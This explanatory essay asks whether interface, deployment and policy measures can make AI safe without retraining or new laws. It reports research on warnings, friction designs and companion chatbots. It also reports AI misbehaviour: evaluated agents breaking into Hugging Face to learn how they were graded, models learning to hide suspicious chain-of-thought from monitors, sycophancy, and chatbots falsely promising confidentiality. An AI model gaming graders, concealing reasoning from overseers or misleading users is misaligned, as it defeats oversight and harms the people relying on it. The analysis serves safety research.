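# Can AI be made safe without new regulation or model retraining?

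## What counts as making AI safer without new laws or retraining?

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm, whether by accident, through deliberate abuse or through its wider effects on society. Much of the public debate is about two remedies, training models differently and passing new laws. Some people argue that much can be done sooner and with less disruption by changing how AI products work, who may use them and which rules companies set for themselves. Judging that claim requires knowing what an AI product consists of, because each remedy acts on a different part of it.

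### The model and what surrounds it

A chatbot runs on a model, a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Modern models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units connected to each other. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. A later stage refines the model, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. After that, the weights stay fixed until somebody trains the model again.

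Few people use a model on its own. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other software. The system's operator usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A filter, which is a separate program and often a trained model too, checks requests, outputs or actions and blocks some of them. Tools let the model search the web or run commands, and a model that carries out tasks this way is an AI agent. Accounts control who can use the system, and the company's own rules cover matters such as which tests a model must pass before release.

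The interface is a working part of an AI product. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Evaluating Harms from Design Patterns in AI Interfaces*, compare an AI product to a home heating system, with the AI as thermostat, the user as the room, and the interface between them. The interface presents the model's output in a form that a designer chose, and it collects the user's response, which becomes the next input. Its design features can also demand, encourage, allow, discourage or refuse a user's action. Small print under an answer discourages blind trust, while an approval prompt demands a decision by halting an agent until the user clicks "allow" or "refuse". Both add friction, meaning a deliberate delay, extra step or limit intended to make a user think or stop.

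*Safe for Whom?* (2025) reports that most safety evaluations send isolated prompts to a model and examine the replies, without including the product around the model or considering a particular user.

### Kinds of measure

| Term | What changes | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface-level measure | What users see or can do in a product | A chatbot suggests a break after an hour of conversation |
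| Deployment-level measure | The set-up around an unchanged model: its system prompt, filters, tool permissions or accounts | A bank removes its assistant's permission to move money |
| Policy-level measure | A rule an organisation sets for itself or promises to follow | A developer promises an outside audit before each release |
| Retraining | The numerical weights of the model that does the work | A developer trains a chatbot on new examples so that it flatters users less |
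| New regulation | The law: binding rules not yet in force at the time of the proposal | A parliament passes an act requiring age checks |

The claim that AI can be made safe without new regulation or retraining concerns measures at the interface, deployment and policy levels, all of which are already in use. In the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe some developers who make users confirm an agent's plan before it acts, and others who filter inputs and outputs. They also report that at least 12 companies have published or announced frameworks for testing and controlling their most capable models. Policy-level measures can also be drastic. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique from system safety engineering, suggests that in many safety-critical settings the logical choice may be to use simpler software instead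 of general-purpose AI. A hospital could follow this advice without a new law or a retrained model.

Retraining covers a wide range of work. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a reported figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning (a further, smaller round of training) at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Control therefore separates retraining from the alternatives more clearly than expense does, at least for the many firms that build products on somebody else's model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that the supplier may update such a model without giving the firm a say. The firm still controls its own screens, prompts and permissions.

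"Without retraining" allows for safety training that models have already had. Nearly all leading models have been trained to resist attacks and refuse some requests, and liability, consumer and criminal law already apply to the companies that sell them. The question is how much more anyone can achieve without changing the models' weights or the statutes.

### Hard cases

Many filters are themselves trained models, so improving one is machine learning and takes data and computing power. It still counts as a deployment-level measure because the weights of the model being filtered stay the same. The same tool can be a deployment-level measure or part of retraining, depending on how the developer uses it, with quite different results. For example, some developers run monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering. A monitor used only to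 raise an alarm leaves the model unchanged. But Bengio and colleagues warn that if the developer uses the monitor's assessments in training, the model may learn to conceal suspicious reasoning while still producing the unwanted output.

A system prompt can transform a model's behaviour without changing its weights, and a user may be unable to tell a model with new instructions from a retrained one. Adding a system prompt is still a deployment-level measure, because deleting it restores the old behaviour. Because prompts, tools and users' ways of working shape behaviour so strongly, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* concludes that nobody can assess a model's safety apart from the system around it. A good test result under one system prompt is therefore weak evidence of the model's safety under another.

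Another measure is a voluntary commitment, a public promise about safety that no statute requires a company to make. Leading AI companies made several at the White House in 2023. The law firm Kelley Drye argues in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce them, because breaking a public promise may deceive consumers. Another law firm, Reed Smith, reports in *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* that in July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which AI products have no exemption from the ban on deceptive conduct. The proposal was not final. A voluntary commitment is still a policy-level measure, but one backed by existing law. However, a ban on deception only holds a company to what it told people, so the FTC cannot use it to strengthen a weak promise or enforce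 one the company never made.

Finally, a statute can require an interface-level measure, such as a message on a screen. The *Notifications* section of New York's General Business Law (New York State Senate, 2025) requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must show the notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while an interaction continues. This requirement was new regulation when lawmakers proposed it and is now existing law.

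This case shows that the question combines a way of changing an AI system, retraining, with a way of compelling changes, regulation. A company can retrain a model by choice, and a legislature can require a pop-up. Evidence on whether a reminder works therefore applies whether a designer or a legislator proposed it, but it is little help in predicting whether companies would show the reminder without a law.

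### Kinds of harm

Five kinds of harm recur in what follows:

- Harm to users in ordinary use comes from a product that people use more or less as intended. Examples are misleading medical advice and the increased loneliness found in a small share of people who use companion apps.
- Agent accidents occur when an AI agent breaks something in the course of a legitimate task, for instance by deleting the wrong files.
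- Misuse is harm caused by a person who uses a model on purpose to do damage, such as a criminal who has it write malicious code.
- Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue aims, or use means, that its developers and users did not want. A mild example is a model that exploits a loophole in a test instead of doing the task.
- Society-wide effects come from mass adoption, even where each product works properly. Early signs include weaker demand for junior staff in some occupations, among them writing.

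The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The longer list divides up the malfunctions because they need different safeguards. An approval prompt that stops an agent from deleting a folder doesn't help someone who received bad advice. Legal writers often sort by injury. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) has six categories: misinformation, bias, loss of privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm. Sorting by injury suits lawmakers, who must say what they want to prevent, but the cause matters more when choosing safeguards. For example, psychological harm may come from months of late-night conversations with a chatbot or from a harasser's fake nude image, and a reminder to take a break can help only with the conversations.

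Severity also depends on setting and scale. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water, which is a nuisance in a laboratory but more serious in the home of a person who needs assistance. It also contrasts one bad driver with a fleet of vehicles that all make the same unsafe choice.

### Three versions of the claim

People who favour these measures make different claims about them. The most modest is that adding a measure reduces some harm when the model and the law stay the same. This claim has to be tested separately for each measure. Controlled comparisons would refute it for a given measure if they found no reduction in harm, or found that the harm had only moved elsewhere.

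There is some direct evidence that the set-up around a model affects its safety. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice radiology questions under several set-ups, including one with no reference material and one with clean evidence supplied. The set-up accounted for more of the variation in accuracy, high-risk errors and dangerous overconfidence than the model family did. However, the researchers wrote the clean evidence knowing the correct answers, so they treat that condition as an upper limit that no hospital could simply install. The result makes it plausible that changing a model's set-up can make it safer, but it doesn't show whether any particular warning or filter works.

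A stronger version is that such measures should come first, either in time, as a stopgap while slower remedies arrive, or in importance. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, defend a version of the claim about importance, limited mainly to misuse. They think most defences against misuse belong outside the model, because a model that drafts an email has no access to the malicious web page the email will link to. They still want models to refuse some content, such as child sexual abuse material, in every context. They also want new rules that would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

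*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to that essay, rejects any blanket ranking and argues that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, to be decided case by case. That seems right. The priority claim fails for a given harm if retraining or legislation would prevent more of it for the same money and effort. As a claim about timing, it also fails if early, visible measures lead companies or lawmakers to put off a remedy that would have worked better.

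The strongest version of the claim is that these measures reduce risk to an acceptable level without further training or new laws. It is false if even one serious kind of harm persists with all of them in place and retraining or a new law would reduce that harm to a tolerable level. Success on the modest claim gives it little support. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) explains why by distinguishing security, which means enforcing a boundary that some owner has drawn, from safety, which is a property of the whole system, including its people and their foreseeable misuse. Taking dangerous tools away from a model can lower risk without showing that the whole system is safe. A company might follow all its own rules, and harm could still come from something they don't cover.

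There is also no agreed standard for acceptable risk. Bengio and colleagues find that company frameworks lack clear methods for defining tolerable risk, and experts disagree over whether current approaches are sufficient. Two people could accept the same evidence and still disagree about what is acceptable because one of them tolerates more risk.

### Defence in depth

Few advocates rest their case on a single safeguard. They rely on defence in depth, the use of several imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with slices of Swiss cheese standing in a row. Each slice is a layer of defence and each hole a weakness in it, and harm occurs only when a threat finds a path through all the holes. Their picture has four layers:

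1. Training interventions, such as rewarding a model for answers that human raters approve of.
2. Deployment interventions, such as filters that make harmful output harder to obtain.
3. Monitoring after deployment, for example hidden marks that help investigators trace AI-generated images.
4. Societal resilience, the capacity of institutions to resist harm, recover from it or adapt to it.

Interface-level and deployment-level measures belong mostly to the second layer, with some monitoring in the third. Policy-level measures determine which layers a company installs and how carefully it maintains them, but aren't a layer themselves. The email scanners that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend against phishing fit best in the fourth layer, where the AI company may have no role. Saying that all these measures are enough means saying that the training layer can stay as weak as it is today, as long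 as the other layers are good enough.

Whether layered safeguards are good enough depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Suppose two filters each miss one attack in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one attack in a hundred passes both, but if the same trick defeats both, one in ten still gets through and the second filter adds nothing. Attackers also look for these weaknesses, and research that Bengio and colleagues cite shows that attacks designed to break each layer can defeat several layers together.

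Some layers of protection can be removed altogether. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. A person who runs a copy privately can leave out the original developer's filters, accounts and monitoring, so safety then depends much more on training and on society's own defences. The layers work mainly against accidents, malfunctions and malicious use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they are likely to be less effective against systemic risks such as job losses, which can result from products that work as intended.

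## Why might design, deployment and company rules be enough?

The claim that these measures can bring risk down to an acceptable level, with no further training and no new laws, needs an argument with five premises:

1. Many present harms depend on how a company presents a model and what it connects the model to.
2. Measures that change the presentation and the connections already exist.
3. Companies can introduce, test and reverse these measures faster than anyone can retrain a model or pass a law.
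4. Companies have reason to use them.
5. The risk that remains is small, or other people can deal with it.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Companies will leave good measures unused if they have too little reason to act. And if the remaining risk is large, serious harm would continue even if a company adopted every available measure. How companies behave and which harms persist would remain unresolved even if the rest of the argument is correct.

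### Harm depends on what surrounds the model

A model that writes a command for deleting files does no damage in an ordinary chat window, because a person has to copy the command and run it. The same model could delete a company's records if it had permission to run commands itself. How a company presents a model can matter as much as what it permits the model to do. Many complaints about companion chatbots, including the lawsuit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, concern products that present a model as a friend or romantic partner.

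*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this downstream safety. Researchers who study general-purpose models more often ask upstream questions, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, without reference to any particular use.

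In their essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the point about the drafted email, that a model lacks the context to recognise harm, to other kinds of misuse. A student cheating on homework and a teacher preparing a sample answer may type the same words. Somebody planning a biological attack would mostly ask about synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of never helping. Even a model that refused to write anything false could help a propagandist, who can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

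Narayanan and Kapoor took the argument further in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They break a phishing attack, which uses fraudulent messages to steal passwords, into steps: scanning social media for personal details, choosing targets, writing the messages and using the stolen passwords. They argue that no step is inherently malicious and that the plan joining the steps exists only in the attacker's own software. A developer might give the model more information about each user to help it detect malicious intent. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would make people less safe, because it would break the security principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the access its task requires, and would create a new store of personal data for thieves to target.

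The obvious objection is that safeguards around a model don't remove its dangerous capabilities. If a model can find security flaws in software, an attacker who gets past its warning screen or filter can use that ability in full. With an open-weight model, there may be no safeguards to get past. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* raises a related objection, rejecting the idea that controlling AI from outside is enough when nobody has aligned the model itself.

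Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI capability is only one of the things an attacker needs to cause harm. An attacker with good biology advice still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and defenders can intervene at each of those points, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Defenders can also use models to find and repair security flaws. Training a model to be useless at finding flaws would leave them worse off, while determined attackers would train their own models. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, restates the argument and adds that open-weight models are only months behind the most capable closed ones. Restricting the best models would therefore delay attackers by a few months at most, and Narayanan and Kapoor would use that time to strengthen hospitals, schools and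 power grids against attack.

This reply is persuasive about where many harms arise, but it supports the five-premise argument less than it first appears to. DNA screening, like email scanning, happens mostly outside the AI company's product, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that strengthening such defences requires legislation and government funding. A reader could therefore agree with everything they say about context and still conclude that new laws are necessary.

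Besides content that is harmful in every context, Narayanan and Kapoor accept refusal for nude images of people, where the harm depends on context. A model can't tell whether the person shown has consented, so it can reliably refuse non-consensual images only by refusing all of them. Many developers accept this trade-off, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it is worthwhile, whereas refusing to write any email would be absurd. Their example suggests that training a model to refuse is a good defence when harmful requests look different from legitimate ones, or when refusing both does little harm. In other cases, safety has to depend more on safeguards outside the model.

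### The measures are already available

Some developers already use confirmation steps, filters and testing frameworks, and AI companies can also borrow a good deal from other industries. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* points to trust and safety, the field in which online shops, games companies and social networks deal with harmful content and abusive customers. It argues that the AI safety debate concentrates on underlying models and neglects the products consumers use, even though people in trust and safety have spent decades developing methods for such products.

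Companies can monitor accounts for misuse, which is easier than getting a model to recognize it. A model has to judge each request as it arrives, whereas the company hosting it can look back over hundreds of requests from one account, and human analysts can compare them with an attack that has already happened. *AI safety is not a model property* draws this contrast and suggests that the risk of suspension or prosecution might also deter some attackers. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it in 2024, however, developers had published too little for anyone to know how well their monitoring worked.

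During an evaluation in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that known methods of AI control would have prevented the break-in. AI control means limiting what an agent can do and monitoring what it does, without relying on the agent to behave well.

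But if the methods were known, it is unclear why one of the world's leading AI companies had not applied them. Safeguards protect people only if companies use them, and they tend to make products slower or less impressive. A visible sign of uncertainty makes an answer seem less authoritative, and an extra confirmation step delays the task. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that this is evidence about companies' willingness to act, and that the premise that the methods are available is still true.

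That answer is correct but incomplete. Availability is itself limited. Kapoor and Narayanan deny that control is solved or that companies can simply apply 30-year-old security methods to agents. They expect control to keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest in research, turn known techniques into usable tools and reorganise so that staff adopt them. Available measures may also be ineffective. Anyone can add an on-screen warning, for example, but users may not read it.

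### Quick to introduce, quick to reverse

Advocates of voluntary rules often point to their speed. When leading AI companies made safety promises at the White House in 2023, the Center for Data Innovation's *Starting with Private Sector Commitments* (2023) welcomed them because such soft law (rules without legal force) can be written and refined much faster than statutes. The Federation of American Scientists likewise describes voluntary frameworks and codes of conduct as generally fast and flexible, though it also discusses what soft law has failed to achieve alone. Changing a product can be even faster than writing voluntary rules.

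| Change | Typical time | Dated example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a system prompt | Hours to days | OpenAI finished releasing an update on 25 April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively. It rewrote the system prompt on the night of 27 April to reduce the flattery |
| Giving an existing model further training | Weeks to months | On 3 October 2025 OpenAI replaced the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with one that responds better to users in distress |
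| Bringing a statute into force | One year to several | The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its duties were due to apply later |

Legislators can act faster than the European example suggests. California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks, was introduced in January 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Even so, a company could rewrite a system prompt hundreds of times in that year.

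Company measures are also easier to test than laws. A company can show a new warning to a randomly chosen half of its users, compare the two groups and remove the warning if it doesn't help. Legislatures can seldom run such experiments, and repealing a law that turned out badly takes another round of votes.

However, a company that has kept the old weights can undo a retraining almost as fast as it can edit a prompt. In the flattery episode, OpenAI began restoring the previous model the day after it changed the prompt, and the rollback took about 24 hours. Producing a better model than the previous one takes longer.

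Companies can also change access quickly. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, then restored access, and OpenAI split the release of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers. Both companies were responding to the US government, so these cases are evidence that they can restrict access at short notice, but not that they would choose to.

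A safeguard that a company can add in an evening can be removed just as quickly. In May 2025, someone at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, changed its system prompt without authorisation, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The process that makes a statute slow to pass also makes it hard to discard when it becomes inconvenient. A statute also binds every company within its scope, including those that would never adopt safeguards voluntarily, while a new system prompt covers only the products that use it.

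Companies can partly meet this objection by publishing their system prompts and requiring a second person to approve any change. These rules guard against mistakes and rogue employees, but they don't help when the company itself decides to drop a safeguard, for example because a rival's product has become more popular without one. Design, deployment and company rules do work faster than other remedies, which is a good reason to use them first, but their speed doesn't show that the slower remedies are unnecessary.

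### Who holds the view

Interface researchers mostly defend the opening premise. The heating-system comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues supports evaluating and improving interfaces, but it doesn't imply that models or laws should stay as they are.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, goes further towards self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (October 2026), its policy analyst Juan Londoño regards a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies as a path towards a self-regulatory standard for the most capable models. Londoño calls the agreement "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves questions unanswered.

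Londoño doesn't support every voluntary scheme. The Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño* (2026), a news release from August, reproduces his criticism of a reported White House plan to test new models by invitation without publishing the results. He asked how the public would know that the models had no major faults, and whether a company could be liable for damage if it had made a false safety claim and still received the government's approval. The self-regulation he favours apparently depends on public disclosure and existing liability law.

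Londoño does not oppose all new legislation either. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), he argues that a single federal AI statute could benefit both consumers and industry if it overrode state laws, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (November 2026), he recommends light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns without sacrificing innovation. A statute that mainly overrode other rules would still be new regulation, so even Cato does not claim that no new law is needed.

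AI companies also stop short of claiming that design, deployment and company rules are enough. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, OpenAI argues that many building blocks of a safety framework already exist in the United States. Some are voluntary, such as arrangements for the government to evaluate models before release, but others are state laws, including SB 53, and OpenAI proposes adding a federal framework to them. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for regulation.

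Other writers accept self-regulation only if the government backs it. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the new White House agreement will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that self-regulation is insufficient. The proposal in Lawfare is a compromise modeled on finance, where FINRA, the brokers' own regulatory body, polices them under federal supervision. Frazier's *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Cato, 2026) opposes applying that arrangement directly to AI.

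Narayanan and Kapoor accept less of the five-premise argument than their slogan might suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they credit training with making models less harmful and biased, and they call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. A review in the law journal Jotwell notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls for a broad range of defences that includes aligning models.

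Kapoor and Narayanan have become more doubtful that companies have reason to act. After the Hugging Face break-in, they admitted they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions to control their agents. They now want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what those agents do.

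## Do warnings, reminders and limits protect people who use chatbots?

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to "Daenerys", a chatbot based on the *Game of Thrones* character, on Character.AI, a service where users talk to artificial characters. According to a lawsuit by his mother, Megan Garcia, the chatbot told him it loved him and sent him sexual messages. In *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety* (2026), Subramanian reports that small text on the site at the time read "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!"

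Such a notice could correct a user who believed Daenerys was a real person or took a character's medical claims as fact. But the text was the same whether the user was writing a fantasy story or describing suicidal thoughts, and it didn't bring anyone else into the conversation. Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers represent Setzer's parents, alleges that no meaningful safeguard operated when he expressed such thoughts.

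Much of the product also worked against the notice. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) described chatbots designed to seem human, gain children's trust and keep them endlessly engaged. Her complaint quotes marketing that promised "AIs that feel alive", and ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot* reports that the company did not require age verification. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, Garcia argues that the warning was neither reasonable nor effective. These are one side's allegations, and nobody can know whether a better notice would have changed the outcome.

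Chatbot characters sometimes contradict the small print. In a complaint about therapist-style chatbots on Character.AI and Meta, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) quotes the chatbots assuring users that everything they say is confidential. Both companies' terms allow them to use conversations for purposes such as marketing and product development. To avoid being misled, a user would have to trust those terms over what the chatbot said.

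### How the measures should work

Companies have many alternatives to a line of small text.

| Measure | How it should help | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users they are talking to AI | Corrects the belief that a person is replying | Some users holding that belief |
| Break reminder | Interrupts a long session so that the user can decide to stop | The user reading it and wanting to stop |
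| Confidence or source display | Helps users see which answers need checking | Accurate signals, and a user who checks |
| Time limit | Reduces total use | Harm that grows with use, and no easy switch to another product |
| Separate version for minors | Removes content or functions that are too risky for children | The company knowing who is a minor |
| Parental controls | Let a parent set restrictions or receive alerts | A linked account, and a parent who responds well |
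| Crisis referral | Connects a person in danger with human help | Recognition of the danger, and the person accepting help |
| Fixed choices in place of open chat | Prevent conversations that the designer did not plan | A task simple enough for a menu |

A warning reduces injuries only if users notice it, think differently about the chatbot, rely on it less and come to less harm as a result. Researchers mostly measure the earlier steps, which they can observe within an hour. None of the experiments described below measured whether a safeguard reduced injuries, so a fall in trust or reliance only suggests that injuries might fall too.

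### Telling people that it is AI

A label that identifies a chatbot as AI has little effect on people who already know it is one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for a government policy, persuade them with facts and conceal that it was trying to persuade them. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation, and a third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and 13.1 points with the label alone, but only 6.3 points among people who had also seen the instructions.

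The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% or 99% of participants knew that they had talked to an AI. People hadn't overlooked the label, since 97.8% of the second group remembered it afterwards. The instructions did add information, because they revealed the chatbot's purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that this effect may weaken as people get used to such notices, and that an operator could describe a chatbot's purpose misleadingly.

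Warnings seem less effective against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any measure. A stronger banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third added that such agreement has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

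Both of the stronger banners slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their willingness to return to it, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Neither banner reliably made people less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may give "a false sense of protection". That concern is reasonable, but the stronger warnings in their trial may still have had a small benefit for how people judged themselves. The results are compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt, and the researchers had decided beforehand that a change of 0.15 would be large enough to matter.

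The results may differ because the conversations were about different things. A policy argument concerns the outside world, whereas flattery concerns users' views of themselves, which Ibrahim and colleagues expect people to find harder to discount. The warnings were also worded differently, since the persuasion trial showed people the instructions their chatbot had received, while the flattery banners described only what the chatbot might do.

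Disclosure matters more when people would otherwise be deceived. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies in which 492 participants did an exercise designed to make strangers feel close quickly. Some received replies written by people and others received replies written by an AI. In emotionally deep conversations, the AI produced more closeness than the human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. A truthful label can therefore protect people who would mistake a chatbot for a person, but it offers much less to those who already know it is a chatbot and love it anyway.

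### Making people stop and think

Designers can also demand effort from users instead of giving them information. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) catalogues 73 earlier designs of this kind. Three come from a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos on people making decisions with an AI's help. One design required people to decide alone, then showed them the AI's suggestion and let them change their minds. Another delayed the suggestion for 30 seconds, and a third hid it until the person asked for it.

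Welzel and Vincent (2026) report in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* that these designs reduced overreliance (accepting an AI's suggestions even when they are wrong), but often also reduced usability and user satisfaction.

Chen and Gero then tested six designs of their own on 24 people. Each participant wrote eight passages of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power: one with each design, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with no AI. After each passage, they rated their workload and how much the writing felt like their own. Later, they solved 50 arithmetic problems intended to clear their short-term memory, then tried to recall what they had written.

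| Design | What the user had to do | Change in ownership (scale of 1 to 5) | Change in recall (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long | +1.92 | +0.23 |
| User Echo | Draft an answer before seeing the model's | +1.04 | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to keep the reply visible | +1.00 | +0.23 |
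| Timer Lockout | Reopen the reply every 15 seconds | +1.21 | +0.29 |
| Less is More | Work with one sentence at a time | +1.38 | +0.21 |
| Elenchus | Answer questions, because the model gives no answers | +2.25 | +0.40 |
| No AI | Write alone | +2.71 | +0.50 |

The changes are relative to the ordinary chatbot, where ownership averaged 2.00 and recall averaged 0.38. All six designs increased workload and took more time. Think Multiplier added an average of 3.41 minutes to the 3.15 minutes people needed with the ordinary chatbot. Writing without a chatbot was faster on average than using any of the six designs, and it gave the strongest sense of ownership and the best recall.

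Extra effort helped most when it went into the writing. Only two designs, Elenchus and Less is More, significantly improved people's ability to pick out their own sentence from three alternatives, and both had people build most of the answer themselves. User Echo required people to contribute an idea but then gave them finished prose that they could simply adopt. With Timer Lockout and Hold Reveal, one participant became preoccupied with the vanishing text instead of developing ideas. Others evaded the rules. One padded prompts with repeated letters to reach the minimum length, and another pasted in text the model had already written.

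Chen and Gero measured involvement in a short writing task but did not test whether people rejected bad advice. The 2021 experiment came closer to testing safety because it measured reliance on wrong suggestions, but neither study showed that anyone avoided an injury.

Showing a chatbot's confidence and sources addresses overreliance with less delay. In research that Welzel and Vincent review, clickable sources made people more likely to rely on correct suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones, whereas explanations increased trust in both. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." also made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the wording. These displays can mislead, because a model may invent a source or sound confident when it is wrong. They are more suitable for someone checking a medicine dose than for someone who wants company.

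### Reminders for people who are already attached

Several US states have passed laws that require companion chatbots to remind users at intervals that they are talking to an AI. In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, argued that these reminders could fail or even do harm. The paper interprets earlier research and does not report a trial of reminders.

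UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains why Laestadius and Campos-Castillo question these reminders. People in relationships with chatbots generally know that their companion isn't human but become strongly attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it won't judge or gossip about them. Since confiding tends to deepen attachment, a reminder that encourages more of it might strengthen the bond that lawmakers want to weaken. The reminder could also be painful for an isolated person whose main support is a chatbot, and the researchers fear that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thinking.

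Campos-Castillo does not reject every reminder. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo calls for research into the wording and timing of reminders, to protect vulnerable users without taking away the benefits that some people get from conversations with chatbots. A reminder that is harmless during a chat about homework might hurt during one about loneliness.

There is better evidence that reminders may fail than that they backfire. Nearly everyone in the persuasion trial knew they were talking to an AI, and the label changed very little. Evidence that confiding deepens attachment doesn't show that reminders make people confide more. Neither label trial found that a plain AI notice made things worse, but both used a single short conversation and neither recruited people already attached to an AI companion.

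A longer experiment could test the argument, and researchers could model it on *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), although that study did not test reminders. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on social health. However, people with a stronger desire for connection attributed more human qualities to it, and people who attributed more human qualities to it reported larger effects on their relationships.

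A trial of reminders would need to recruit existing users of a companion app, including many who are isolated. One group would receive no reminders, another would receive one every three hours of use, and a third would receive one only after an emotional conversation had ended. Researchers would record loneliness at the start, measure distress soon after each reminder, and track emotional dependence and contact with other people for several months. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right about the danger of reminders, the three-hour reminders should increase distress or dependence among the most isolated users. Clinicians would need to be able to stop the trial early.

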